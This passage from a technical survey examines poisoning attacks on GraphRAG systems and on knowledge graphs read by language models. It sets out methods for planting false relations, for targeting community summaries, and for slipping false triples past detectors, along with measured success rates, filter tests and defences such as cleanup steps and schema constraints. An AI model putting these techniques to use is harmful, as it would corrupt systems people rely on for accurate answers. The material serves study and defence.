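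The false claim is more likely to survive in a relationship description than in the description of a much-discussed entity. The bridge's description combines the planted passage with the most clean text. If 40 clean passages discuss the bridge, the model has to condense them together with the planted one, and it may omit the false claim or mention it only briefly. No clean passage mentions a relationship between Morrow and the bridge, so the description of that relationship draws only on planted text. The true relationship, between Calder and the bridge, has a separate description.

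If the claim survives, merging can make it more convincing. A reader of the original page might notice that it came from an unknown website, but the merged description places the claim among true statements in the same style and doesn't show its source. Local search also compares questions with these descriptions, so a description of Morrow that mentions the bridge is more likely to match a question about the bridge.

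### Clustering and ranking in a small graph

The number of links around the false claim affects which cluster it joins and how high its relationship ranks. Suppose the graph starts with two groups:

- **Bridge group:** Harwick Bridge, Calder & Sons, the town of Harwick and the River Wend, all linked to one another.
- **Harbor group:** a pier, a lighthouse and a ferry terminal, all linked to one another, plus Morrow Engineering, which is linked only to the pier.

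The Leiden algorithm, which GraphRAG uses for clustering, looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. A common way to score a grouping is its modularity:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (D/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the clusters. L is the number of links inside a cluster, D is the sum of its members' link counts, and m is the number of links in the whole graph. The second term subtracts the share of links that would fall inside the cluster by chance.

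The false sentence adds a link between Morrow and the bridge. The attacker can then plant sentences that link Morrow to the town and the river. The table compares the modularity when Morrow stays in the harbor group with the modularity when it moves to the bridge group.

| Planted links from Morrow | Calder's links | Morrow's links | Q with Morrow in harbor group | Q with Morrow in bridge group |
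|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 3 | 2 | **0.393** | 0.343 |
| Bridge and town | 3 | 3 | 0.319 | **0.330** |
| Bridge, town and river | 3 | 4 | 0.257 | **0.317** |

With only the false sentence, Morrow stays in the harbor group, and the true relationship ranks higher because Calder has more links. One extra link moves Morrow to the bridge group and makes the two relationships rank equally, and a second makes the false relationship rank higher.

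Repeating the same sentence would work less well. It adds weight to the link between Morrow and the bridge, which can affect clustering, but it gives Morrow no new neighbors. Liang and colleagues found that extra copies of GRAGPoison's texts barely raised its success rate. Adding up to about five new supporting relations for each false relation helped much more, but going from five to ten added only about one percentage point.

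### Writing the community summaries

The language model then summarizes each cluster. If Morrow is still in the harbor cluster, its link to the bridge runs between two clusters and may appear in neither summary. If Morrow has moved to the bridge cluster, that cluster's summary can name both firms.

When a large cluster's descriptions don't all fit in the context window, GraphRAG leaves out the least connected relationships, so a poorly connected false claim may never reach the model that writes the summary. Summaries of larger clusters may draw on those of smaller ones, and the model may omit the claim at this step too. A false claim that remains in a summary can influence any answer based on it, including answers to questions the attacker never considered.

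Wen and colleagues' targeted attack looks for the summaries that are easiest to influence. The attacker picks an entity from the target question and scores each community that contains it:

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + T)

D is the number of links the entity has within the community. C is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often the shortest path between two other entities passes through the entity. T is the length of the community summary. The score is highest when the entity is central and the summary is short. All else equal, a summary of length 100 scores about 1.5 times as high as one of length 1,000.

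The attacker then collects the source text chunks for the entity and its immediate neighbors and ranks them by a second score. This score gives a weight of 0.5 to the importance of the chunk's entity in this small subgraph, 0.3 to similarity to the question and 0.2 to emotional tone. A language model rewrites the top chunks to change facts or tone while keeping the style.

Rewriting a passage has an advantage over adding a new page, because it can replace the true claim with the false one. Unless other passages repeat the true claim, no clean text remains to contradict the poison.

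The attack succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*, 91.2% about Wikipedia's page on Japan's asset price bubble and 89.5% about its page on the 2007–2008 financial crisis. An attack counted as successful if another language model judged that the system had given the poisoned answer. PoisonedRAG averaged 70.4% on the same documents. Changing only the top-ranked chunk gave a success rate of 55.8%, changing two chunks gave 81.3% and changing three gave 91.2%. Changing more than three made little difference.

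The paper's summary pairs the 93.1% with a 48-word change, but that was the smallest edit. Edits averaged 155 words for *The Little Prince* and more than 300 for each Wikipedia page, or about 0.8% of the page by the paper's count.

### The access these edits need

Wen and colleagues say that their attacker cannot see the graph. This description fits the untargeted attack but not the targeted one, which uses the entity's links, its centrality and the length of the community summary. Chen and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because they judged that it needs full access to the database.

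An attacker could get around this by building a similar graph from the same public documents. They would need to know which documents the system uses, and their copy might differ from the real graph. Even a poor copy might be good enough, since ranking chunks only by similarity to the question still gave a success rate of 58.2%.

Both attacks also require permission to change existing text, so someone who can only publish a new website cannot carry out either one. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, but the edit has to remain until the system next collects the page. In a company's document store, the attacker would need an account that can modify other people's files.

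If the edits get in, checking the text is unlikely to find them. Wen and colleagues tried a perplexity filter and a language model prompted to look for altered passages. Neither found more than 12% of the poisoned chunks in either attack, and most of the chunks they flagged were clean.

### Local search and the final prompt

When a user asks who built Harwick Bridge, local search first selects the entities whose descriptions best match the question. These might be the bridge, Calder and Morrow. Liang and colleagues explain that GraphRAG then ranks relationships between two selected entities above those with only one selected endpoint. Within each group, it ranks relationships by the number of links their endpoints have. It ranks communities by how many selected entities they contain.

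A false relationship therefore gets a large advantage if Morrow is among the selected entities. Whether Morrow is selected depends mostly on the description written during merging. If Morrow has also moved to the bridge community, that community contains all three selected entities and will probably rank first. Its summary may then repeat the false claim next to the relationship itself.

The final prompt can still contain the true claim alongside the false one, so the model could answer from either. GRAGPoison's results suggest that a false claim that reaches the prompt often determines the answer. On MuSiQue, the injected relation appeared in the reasoning of 91.9% of responses, and 89.2% of answers were wrong. On medical questions, the figures were 82.3% and 75.8%.

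Adding clean text to the corpus did little to weaken the attack. Liang and colleagues built graphs from a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the MuSiQue corpus. GRAGPoison's success rate was only about three points lower on the full corpus than on a quarter of it. Most of the extra text was probably about other subjects, so it did not displace the false relations from the prompt.

### Why global search is harder to poison

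Global search depends much more on the summaries, and attacks on it succeed less often. The table shows targeted success rates from Chen and colleagues for KEPo, the attack that gives a false claim an invented history. The rates are for the version that links several poisoned clusters.

| System and search | Graph-Story | Graph-Medical | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-GraphRAG, local | 71.2% | 64.3% | 83.9% | 73.1% |
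| nano-GraphRAG, global | 43.9% | 44.8% | 10.7% | 33.1% |
| LightRAG, local | 65.1% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 67.0% |
| LightRAG, global | 52.3% | 44.9% | 59.2% | 52.1% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to dilution. A small amount of targeted text can rank highly in local search, which retrieves individual entities and relationships, but it rarely dominates the summary of a whole community. Because KEPo ties its false claims to true facts, global search can still retrieve the right community and the false claim within it.

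This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't account for all the results. Most of the 40-point gap on nano-GraphRAG comes from MuSiQue, where the gap is 73 points. It averages about 23 points on the other two datasets. MuSiQue questions are about particular facts, and a summary of many entities can easily leave out any one fact, whether true or false. The low success rate on MuSiQue may partly reflect this general loss of detail.

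The attack on global search succeeded on only 7.1% of the MuSiQue questions that the system had answered correctly beforehand, compared with 79.5% for local search. Unanswered questions therefore do not fully explain the low success rate, although a response with no definite answer counts as a failed attack. Some of the correct answers given before the attack may have come from the language model's own knowledge, which planted text in a summary would not necessarily override.

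LightRAG's result is also hard to explain by dilution. LightRAG builds no communities, yet its global search was 15 points harder to poison, perhaps because a false claim about one entity poorly matches the broad themes of a question.

The results may not apply to Microsoft's original system either. Its global search drafts partial answers from all the community summaries, not just the highest-ranked ones that nano-GraphRAG uses, so a poisoned community doesn't have to outrank the others to be read. If the poisoned summary names a builder and most other summaries never mention the bridge, the draft based on it could receive one of the highest helpfulness scores. But drafts based on clean summaries might supply the correct answer, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger without a test on Microsoft's version.

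### Text that a filter blocked still reached the prompt

HE tested a filter that kept passages out of LightRAG's prompt unless their document was on an approved list. The filter ran at query time, after LightRAG had built the graph from every document.

To find out what the filter would do to honest documents, HE indexed a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The results were surprising:

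| Status of the amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the index | 3 of 20 |
| In the index, but not on the approved list | 17 of 20 |
| In the index and on the approved list | 16 of 20 |

Blocking the amendment's passages made no measurable difference. For 16 of the questions, the amendment had wording distinctive enough to search for, so HE recorded the full prompt three times for each. With those passages blocked, the wording appeared in the entity or relationship descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions, but never among the passages. When the amendment was not in the index, none of the 48 prompts contained its wording.

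This test used unpoisoned text, so 14 out of 16 is not the rate for poisoned text. The direct evidence on poisoned text comes from only two questions, on both of which an attack had succeeded despite the filter. HE recorded three prompts for each question. The false claim appeared in the relationship descriptions of all six prompts and the entity descriptions of four, but never in the passages. This is consistent with relationship descriptions preserving false claims better, but two questions are too few to establish it.

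The descriptions were a much weaker route for the poison than for the amendment. With the filter on, the graph attack produced the false value in 5 of 216 answers, compared with 34 without the filter. The poison probably did worse because it had to compete with official passages that gave the correct value, whereas few other sources could answer the questions about the amendment. The attacker also hadn't written the poison to survive in descriptions, and text written for that purpose might do better.

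A filter that checks only passages can miss injected text in entity descriptions and community summaries. HE recommends checking documents before indexing to keep unapproved text out of the descriptions.

### Spread to other questions

Evidence is mixed on whether poison affects questions that the attacker didn't target. Some effect would be expected, because the same merged descriptions and summaries are used to answer many questions.

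Liang and colleagues found no change in the answers to randomly chosen untargeted questions. HE found that accuracy on untargeted questions was 4 points lower after the text attack. The system lost 13 correct answers and gained 7, and the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 9.1, so the drop could be due to chance. With the graph turned off, accuracy on these questions barely changed, but that run was too small to show that the graph caused the drop.

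Random questions are also a weak test, because most of them have nothing to do with the poisoned entities. Questions about those entities' neighbors would be more informative. In the bridge example, these could include what else Morrow has built or which firms have worked in Harwick. Wen and colleagues' untargeted attack shows that widespread damage is possible when an attacker aims for it, but not how often an attack on one question affects the answers to others.

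None of these four studies reports in its main results how many community summaries contained a false claim after an attack. Successful attacks on global search suggest that some did, but a researcher would have to read the summaries to learn at which step the other false claims disappeared.

### Removing poison from an index

Deleting the page about Morrow removes the original passage, but the false claim may remain in three descriptions and one or more summaries. In HE's amendment test, which shows what could happen after such a deletion, the system could no longer use the amendment's passages but still answered 17 of the 20 questions from what remained.

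A thorough cleanup would have to repeat most of the steps that spread the claim:

1. Delete the planted passages and any relationships that no other passage supports.
2. Rewrite the descriptions of every entity and relationship that the planted passages mention.
3. Cluster the graph again, since the false links may have moved entities such as Morrow.
4. Rewrite the summaries of the affected clusters and of the larger clusters that contain them.

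Descriptions have to be rewritten from the remaining source passages, because the old ones already contain the false claim. LightRAG can trace an entity back to the chunks that mention it, which helps find the affected descriptions. But a merged description doesn't record which chunk supplied which sentence, so nobody can simply delete the poisoned part.

None of the four studies tested whether deleting a poisoned document stops the false answers. Liang and colleagues say that GraphRAG needs a complete re-indexing whenever its corpus changes, and they rebuilt the graph for each corpus size they tested. Rebuilding from a clean corpus is the safest way to remove the poison, but the language model has to read every chunk again. For HE's fairly small collection, that would mean at least 850 model calls before merging descriptions.

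## False triples written straight into a knowledge graph

A sentence planted in a document has to survive extraction and merging to enter an extracted graph. In a curated graph, the attacker writes the triple directly, and the database stores it unchanged. A retriever still has to select the triple, and the model still has to use it.

### Earlier attacks on embeddings and graph reasoning

Researchers were poisoning knowledge graphs before language models read them. The usual target was link prediction, in which a program learns an embedding for every entity and relation and uses these to guess facts that the graph lacks. In TransE, one of the simplest methods, the head's embedding plus the relation's should come close to the tail's:

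h + r ≈ t

If Cardiff is at (1, 2) and locatedIn is (3, 0), the tail should be near their sum, (4, 2). A program that has placed Wales there will rank it highly. False triples about Cardiff can move Cardiff's embedding the next time the program trains, lowering Wales in the ranking.

In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) worked out which way to move an entity's embedding to lower a target fact's score fastest. They then looked for triples to add that would be plausible with the entity in its new position but not in its old one.

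On WN18, a graph of English words, TransE ranked the correct entity in its top ten for 70% of the target facts before the attack. Adding six triples per target cut that share to 53%, and deleting one triple per target cut it to 26%. Additions had much less effect on FB15k, a part of Freebase in which each entity has more facts. Adding eight triples per target lowered the share from 49% to 42%, while random additions lowered it to 46%.

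*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) exploits patterns that the embeddings learn, such as the symmetry of marriage. Adding the false triple "B married A" also raises the model's confidence that A married B. Raising its confidence in this decoy can lower its confidence in the true fact.

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, studied attacks on questions that require several links rather than one, such as how to treat the illness behind a set of symptoms. Their attacker has only 50% to 70% of the graph's facts and trains a stand-in system on them. The attacker calculates which embeddings would produce the chosen answer, then searches for plausible triples that would move the real embeddings close to those values.

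On a medical graph with 5.6 million facts, the attacker's chosen treatment appeared in the top five for 86% of target questions, up from 10%. A chosen diagnosis rose only from 2% to 37%. The figures reached 97% and 52% when the attacker also planted misleading evidence that ended up in the questions.

### What changed when language models became the readers

The earlier attacks changed the numbers a program learned in training. Nobody had to read the false triples, and they took effect only when the program was trained again. A language model usually receives triples as text, so if the system searches the live graph, a false triple can affect the answer to the next question.

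The attacker no longer has to calculate how embeddings will move, but the false triple must be plausible. A language model may ignore a triple that contradicts what it learned in training, such as one that puts Paris in Peru.

### Building a false chain

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their attack with the question of which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in. The film was shot in Massachusetts, so a graph might contain this chain, with the relation names simplified here:

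(Manchester by the Sea, filmedIn, Manchester) → (Manchester, locatedIn, Massachusetts) → (Massachusetts, partOf, United States)

In the illustration, the attacker adds one link from Manchester to England. The graph already records that England is part of the United Kingdom, so a second chain now leads from the film to the wrong country. The false link looks reasonable because a much larger Manchester is in England.

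To automate this, the attacker first has GPT-4 suggest wrong answers and keeps five that match entities already in the graph. The answers should be of the right type, which is countries for this question, because a model would probably reject a person or an event even if the retriever found it.

The attacker then needs relation paths that could lead from the film to a country, such as filmedIn, locatedIn, partOf. General-purpose models often don't know which relations a graph contains, so Zhao and colleagues use a version of Llama 2 trained for questions about knowledge graphs. The training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

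(1/|W\*|) · Σ log P(w | q), for w in W\*

W\* is the set of shortest relation paths from the entity in question q to its correct answer, and P(w | q) is the probability the model assigns to path w. The trained model can predict likely paths for new questions, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct answers.

Finally, the attacker follows each path through the graph, stops one relation before the end and attaches a wrong answer there. For the path above, the true triples lead to Massachusetts, and the false one would be (Massachusetts, partOf, United Kingdom), which is more obviously false than the one in the illustration.

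When the graph has too few matching chains, the attacker picks a random entity as a bridge and adds triples on both sides of it. This can create nonsensical links that a type rule might reject.

The attack can insert up to four triples per wrong answer, or at most 20 per question. Many of the test questions need only one fact. For these questions there is no chain to complete, so the attack adds wrong answers next to the right one.

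### What the attack did to four systems

Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on 1,628 questions from WebQSP and 3,531 from Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), both based on Freebase. About 65% of the WebQSP questions and 41% of the CWQ questions need only one fact. Each question comes with its own extract of Freebase, averaging about 4,200 triples, so the false triples made the average extract about 0.5% larger.

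The four systems use the graph in different ways:

- RoG has a graph-trained language model propose relation paths, collects the matching chains and has the same model answer from them.
- GCR has a graph-trained model propose chains and candidate answers, from which GPT-3.5 writes the final answer.
- SubgraphRAG scores triples one by one and gives the best to GPT-3.5 as text.
- G-retriever selects a connected subgraph by embedding similarity and gives the language model a numerical encoding of it.

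The table shows the share of questions in each category before and after the attack. The last column gives only the figure after the attack and counts any of the attacker's five answers.

| System and dataset | At least one correct answer | Correct answer first | Exactly the correct answers | Attacker's answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 85.9% → 75.6% | 79.6% → 48.5% | 45.8% → 8.9% | 42.8% |
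| GCR, WebQSP | 89.8% → 85.8% | 78.5% → 69.1% | 44.3% → 34.5% | 14.4% |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 80.3% → 76.0% | 76.7% → 66.2% | 51.3% → 27.5% | 18.9% |
| G-retriever, WebQSP | 72.4% → 67.4% | 64.5% → 59.6% | 31.9% → 25.9% | 15.0% |
| RoG, CWQ | 64.9% → 48.0% | 56.9% → 40.0% | 47.2% → 26.7% | 43.2% |
| GCR, CWQ | 62.5% → 57.5% | 53.0% → 47.4% | 36.8% → 31.4% | 19.1% |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 56.6% → 50.9% | 53.9% → 46.3% | 41.6% → 32.9% | 29.0% |

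Zhao and colleagues did not test G-retriever on CWQ because processing the data would have taken more than 100 hours. They write that SubgraphRAG's exact matches dropped by 65% and 34%, but their results table supports drops of only 46% and 21%.

The drop in RoG's exact-match score from 45.8% to 8.9% is the most dramatic result, but a single false item stops an answer from being an exact match. The attack's stated goal is stricter because it requires every correct answer to be absent. By that standard, the attack spoiled only about 10% more of the WebQSP questions for RoG and 4% to 5% more for the other systems. It mostly added wrong answers to lists that still contained a right one, which can still do harm, especially when the wrong answer comes first.

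Some of the damage on CWQ didn't depend on the false chains. As a control, Zhao and colleagues added 20 triples per question in which they had replaced one entity at random. These alone lowered the share of CWQ questions for which RoG gave any correct answer from 64.9% to 56.4%, about half the drop caused by the attack. On WebQSP, the random triples made little difference.

The last column probably overstates the attack's effect too. SubgraphRAG put one of the attacker's answers first on 29.0% of CWQ questions, but the share with a correct answer first fell by less than eight points. So most of those false answers must have come on questions the system would have got wrong anyway, unless the poison also corrected many mistakes. GPT-4 had chosen false answers that sound plausible, so the systems may sometimes have given them without any poison. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often that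 happened.

An attack limited to ten triples per question instead of 20 still did most of the damage, reducing RoG's exact matches on WebQSP to 11.7%. Raising the limit to 30 made almost no further difference.

### Retrieved but not always used

Zhao and colleagues report that the retrieved material included at least one false triple for more than 90% of attacked questions. This can't be true of SubgraphRAG alone, because their chart shows no rate above 88% for that system. Even so, the retrievers did little to keep false triples out.

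The models used the false triples less often than the retrievers returned them. SubgraphRAG gave a false answer on only about half of the CWQ questions for which it had retrieved one. But when a system used the false triples, false answers usually made up a large part of its response.

One question asks which languages are spoken in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, to a government post. Before the attack, RoG answered only Spanish, one of five correct languages listed in the dataset. After the attack, it retrieved one chain leading to Spanish and six leading to wrong languages. One of the six combined the false claim that Bachelet has German nationality with the true fact that people in Germany speak German.

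RoG answered "Italian, German, French and Spanish". It left out Dutch and Portuguese, although it had retrieved false chains for both. The reason isn't clear, since the chains for Italian and French were no more believable.

The model that writes the answer only partly explains why some systems resisted poisoning better. GPT-3.5 writes GCR's final answers, and Zhao and colleagues also tested it as the answering model in RoG. On WebQSP, the share of questions whose first answer was correct fell by 9 points in GCR and 28 points in RoG. GCR's first model had already narrowed down the candidates, which may have removed many of the false ones.

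RoG was also an unusually easy target for this attack, because the attacker used RoG's own path-proposing model to place the false triples on paths that RoG was likely to search. Zhao and colleagues still call the attack black-box, because the attacker never interacts with the deployed system or observes its internal behavior. But the results for the other three systems better indicate what would happen if the attacker didn't have the retriever's model.

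### Whether better graph reasoners are easier to mislead

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models better at reasoning over graphs are also more sensitive to poisoned ones. They kept RoG's retrieved chains the same and changed only the model that answered from them. The scores below are F1 on WebQSP, which falls when a response includes wrong answers or omits correct ones.

| Answering model | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
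|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 32.0 | 22.2 | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.5 | 36.2 | 20.3 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.7 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 24.0 | 39% |
| RoG's own model | 70.3 | 38.1 | 32.3 | 46% |

The stronger models lost more points, but they also started with higher scores. As a share of the original score, the loss shows no clear trend with model strength. RoG's own model lost 46%, and Llama 2, the weakest of the six, lost 44%. On exact matches, Llama 2 lost the largest share, about 97%.

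RoG's model still had the highest F1 score after the attack, so replacing it with a weaker reasoner would not have given users better answers. Training a model to answer from graph paths plausibly makes it more likely to follow false ones, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

### What the attacker must see and edit

Although the attacker doesn't need access to the system, they still need to know the questions in advance, have a copy of the graph to search for chains, and have permission to add triples. The last two are easy to get on Wikidata, but getting them for a hospital's private graph would require an insider or a stolen account.

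The exact wording of a question probably matters less than it does for PoisonedRAG, since the same false triple could mislead anyone who asks where *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed. The experiment couldn't measure how many questions one false triple would affect, because each question had its own extract of the graph.

Zhao and colleagues' attacker cannot delete triples, and it is unclear how much that limits the attack. Deletion was the stronger method in Zhang and colleagues' attacks on embeddings. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *GraphRAG-LTM* that deletion had a much smaller effect on graphs extracted from documents. Their attacker rewords the user's question to spoil the search, then deletes triples that connect different documents. With Llama 3 8B, the rewording cut the average answer score from 30.8 to 14.7, and the deletions then lowered it only to 13.9. The model could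 still read passages from the source documents, so it depended less on the triples than it would with a curated graph.

*Making Theft Useless* (2026) proposes that owners of private graphs, who have the most access to them, plant false triples so that a stolen copy gives bad answers.

### Newer models and a company's code graph

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, tested direct edits with more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They poisoned a working graph of about 42 million nodes that records, among other things, which functions in a company's software call which others. AI agents query it by writing database commands, so a false entry only has to match the query, not rank highly.

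The attacker needs write access to the database. In the system studied, any logged-in user could change the graph because the agents' tools shared a database connection that didn't check each user's permissions.

One of their attacks added three nodes describing a function that receives a user's request, one that cleans the input and one that runs a database command. The cleaning function didn't exist. Before the attack, an agent said it couldn't confirm that the software cleaned its input. Afterwards, it concluded that the software appeared to be protected against SQL injection, in which an intruder hides database commands in ordinary input.

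When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked nine models directly whether the software was protected, the models accepted the false claim in all 269 valid trials. That count includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that accepted the claim but added caveats. If those six are not counted as acceptances, Sonnet's acceptance rate falls to 80%.

The result depended heavily on the question. Three of the models also received an open-ended request to analyze the function's security and accepted the claim in only 3%, 7% and 55% of trials. The 100% figure therefore doesn't apply to every use, though many agents do ask a graph direct questions.

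Acceptance also depended on how carefully the attacker wrote the false entries. The same three models never accepted entries with suspicious names. They accepted entries with reasonable names but other warning signs, such as the wrong type of file, in 15% to 32% of trials, and entries with correct names and a reference to a known security standard in 100%. In a separate attack that presented plainly insecure code as the company's usual practice, the acceptance rate was only 0% to 20%, probably because the models could recognize bad code without consulting the graph.

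GPT-5.1's response also depended on how the false claim reached it. The model rejected the claim every time it was ordinary text in the user's message and accepted it every time a database tool returned it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted the claim nearly every time either way.

These rates are much higher than SubgraphRAG's adoption rate of about one half, but newer models aren't necessarily easier to mislead, because the tests differed. Zhao and colleagues asked about public facts, which a model may have learned in training, and left the true triples in the graph. A model wouldn't have learned a company's private code in training, and nothing in the poisoned results contradicted the false function. When the agents could check the graph against other tools, acceptance fell to between 0% and 25%.

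## Error detection and schema constraints as filters against false facts

Triples in a curated graph are easy to check for false facts because they all have the same three parts. Software can test millions of them against one rule, such as that only a person can be a chief executive. A language model would have to work out what a paragraph claims before the paragraph could be tested the same way. This ease of checking is the best reason to expect that a structured source can keep false facts out.

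Schema constraints catch errors such as a city listed as a chief executive. Poisoned facts are usually more believable, so graph owners may also need statistical detectors and outside evidence, which have their own problems.

### What schema constraints can express

Suppose a graph contains a true triple about an invented company: (Tarnfield Foods, chiefExecutive, Dana Reyes). Its owner could write four kinds of rule:

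- **Type:** every entity belongs to a type, such as Company, Person or City.
- **Domain and range:** chiefExecutive must start from a Company (its domain) and lead to a Person (its range).
- **Cardinality:** a company has at most one current chief executive.
- **Disjointness:** nothing can be both a Person and a City.

Developers often write these rules in SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a web standard. They group the rules for each type of entity into a "shape". A program called a validator compares the graph with the shapes and lists every violation.

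An older standard, RDF Schema, also has domains and ranges, but it uses them to draw conclusions. If a triple names Leeds as the chief executive, software that follows RDF Schema concludes that Leeds is a person. Only a separate disjointness rule can turn that conclusion into a contradiction.

Wikidata's schema constraints are called property constraints. Editors can specify which types of item a property should connect and whether it should have a single value. The site warns about violations, which helps people find mistakes, but an editor can usually save the statement anyway because true facts sometimes break sensible rules.

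### Four false triples

Suppose the owner of the Tarnfield graph is stricter than Wikidata and rejects any triple that breaks a rule. Someone tries to add four false triples.

| Kind of falsehood | Triple | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type error | (Tarnfield Foods, chiefExecutive, Leeds) | Fails the range and disjointness rules |
| Second value for a single-valued relation | (Tarnfield Foods, chiefExecutive, Paul Marsh) | Fails the cardinality rule |
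| False fact of the right type | (Tarnfield Foods, supplier, Brack Chemicals) | Passes |
| False but newer value | (Tarnfield Foods, chiefExecutive, Paul Marsh), starting 1 October 2026 | Passes if the system lets a newer value replace an older one |

Only the type error is wrong regardless of what else the graph contains. The cardinality rule shows that Reyes and Marsh can't both be the current chief executive, but it doesn't show which of them is. If the attacker had added Marsh while the graph listed no chief executive, the rule would later have rejected Reyes.

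Rules about types or numbers of values can't catch the false supplier, because Brack Chemicals is a company and a company can have many suppliers.

The fourth triple is hard to block because companies do change their chief executives. If the graph's owner blocked every change to an existing value, the graph would soon be out of date. The owner therefore has to allow updates, and an attacker can imitate an ordinary one.

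*Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) shows that SHACL can catch missing facts. A language model extracts facts about machine-learning models used in materials science, a SHACL validator lists the violations, and a language model corrects them. This repeats until the validator finds no new violations. In one case, the loop added the missing name of the dataset used to pre-train the model AlchemBERT, though the wrong dataset would presumably have satisfied the same rule.

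### Scoring how plausible a triple is

Statistical detectors look for triples that don't fit the rest of the graph, so nobody has to write a rule for each kind of mistake. Many of them use embeddings. TransE, the method that places a tail entity near the sum of the head and the relation, gives each triple the score

‖h + r − t‖

which is the distance between that sum and the actual tail. A larger distance makes the triple more suspicious.

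In the earlier example, Cardiff was at (1, 2) and locatedIn was (3, 0), so the expected tail was at (4, 2). If Wales is at (4, 2), the true triple scores 0. If Peru is at (7, 6), the false triple (Cardiff, locatedIn, Peru) scores 5. But England has much in common with Wales, so it might be at (4, 3). The false triple (Cardiff, locatedIn, England) would then score only 1.

The program also learns its embeddings from the graph it is supposed to check, so any false triples already in the graph shift the embeddings toward positions that make those triples look plausible.

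Other detectors use the paths between two entities. If Cardiff is in Wales, the graph probably connects them in other ways, perhaps through a university or a rugby club. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes an early method that gives less weight to paths through generic entities, meaning those with many links. A path through "United Kingdom" is weak evidence because many places have one. A later version also considers whether the relations along the path are similar in meaning to the claimed relation.

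*Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption* (Liu, Liu and Hu, 2023) combines evidence from the graph and from text. Its detector, CCA, hides one entity in a triple and tries to predict it twice, once from a sample of the other entity's neighbors and once from the other entity's written description. CCA treats a triple as suspicious if the hidden entity is hard to predict or if the two kinds of evidence disagree.

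### Random errors and believable errors

Researchers often test detectors by swapping an entity in a true triple for a random one, which tends to produce absurd facts, such as a person whose profession is Belgium. Liu and colleagues argue that real mistakes are more believable. They found a triple in a standard test graph that gives George Lopez's profession as disc jockey instead of comedian.

The experiment measured the difference by adding errors to two graphs: FB15K-237, which is based on Freebase, and WN18RR, which consists of English words. A random error could use any entity as the replacement, while a believable error had to use one that appeared with the same relation elsewhere in the graph. About 5% of the triples were errors, and each detector flagged the 5% it scored as most suspicious. The table shows the share of flagged triples that were errors. CAGED is a newer detector that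 uses TransE's score as one component.

| Detector and graph | Random errors | Believable errors |
|---|---|---|
| TransE, FB15K-237 | 72.6% | 30.3% |
| CAGED, FB15K-237 | 75.8% | 36.7% |
| TransE, WN18RR | 43.4% | 36.1% |
| CAGED, WN18RR | 48.6% | 38.4% |

The detectors flagged as many triples as there were errors, so these figures are also the share of errors they found. Flagging at random would score about 5%, so even the worst result is about six times better than chance. But TransE missed about 70% of the believable errors on FB15K-237.

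Flagging fewer triples improves precision but finds fewer errors. When TransE flagged only the most suspicious 1% of triples in FB15K-237, 61.1% of the flagged triples were believable errors, but these made up only about 12% of all the errors in the graph.

Liu and colleagues also tested what they call "adversarial" errors, which came from a program that automatically fills gaps in graphs, not from an attacker. They report that CCA beat earlier detectors, most clearly on the believable and "adversarial" errors. Their work dates from 2023, and a detector built on a current language model might do better, particularly on well-known facts.

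### When nearly every triple is true

These tests also contain far more errors than a poisoned graph would. Suppose an attacker added 100 of a graph's 1,000,000 triples, and a detector catches 95% of false triples and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. That detector would be much better than any result in the table.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the graph | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
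| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged triples are false. Checking them all by hand, at a minute each, would take about 835 hours. Deleting them automatically would remove about 526 true facts for every false one.

The general formula is

P(false | flagged) = s·b / [s·b + w·(1 − b)]

Here s is the share of false triples that the detector catches, w is the share of true triples that it wrongly flags, and b is the share of all triples that are false (the base rate). In the example, b is 0.0001, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 true triples.

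The same detector would be very useful on a graph with many ordinary mistakes. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of the triples in NELL, an automatically built graph, are wrong. At that rate, 87% of the detector's flags would be correct. A detector that has worked well on extraction errors may therefore be almost useless for finding a small amount of poison.

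Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but not enough. Even if their mistakes were independent, the pair would catch 90 of the 100 false triples but also flag about 2,500 true ones, so fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, because a rare but true fact can look odd to both.

Checking triples as they arrive helps more. If the 100 false triples come in a batch with 900 true ones, the detector flags 140 triples, 95 of which are false. The attacker can get around this check by adding false triples slowly. If only one in every 1,000 new triples is false, only about 2% of the flagged triples are false.

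### Attacks that stay within the rules

Zhao and colleagues' attack on curated graphs is harder to filter out than random errors, because it reuses the graph's own entities and relations and usually gives wrong answers of the right type. A published schema can also help the attacker. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier attacks on graph completion that used the graph's type information to choose replacements of the right type.

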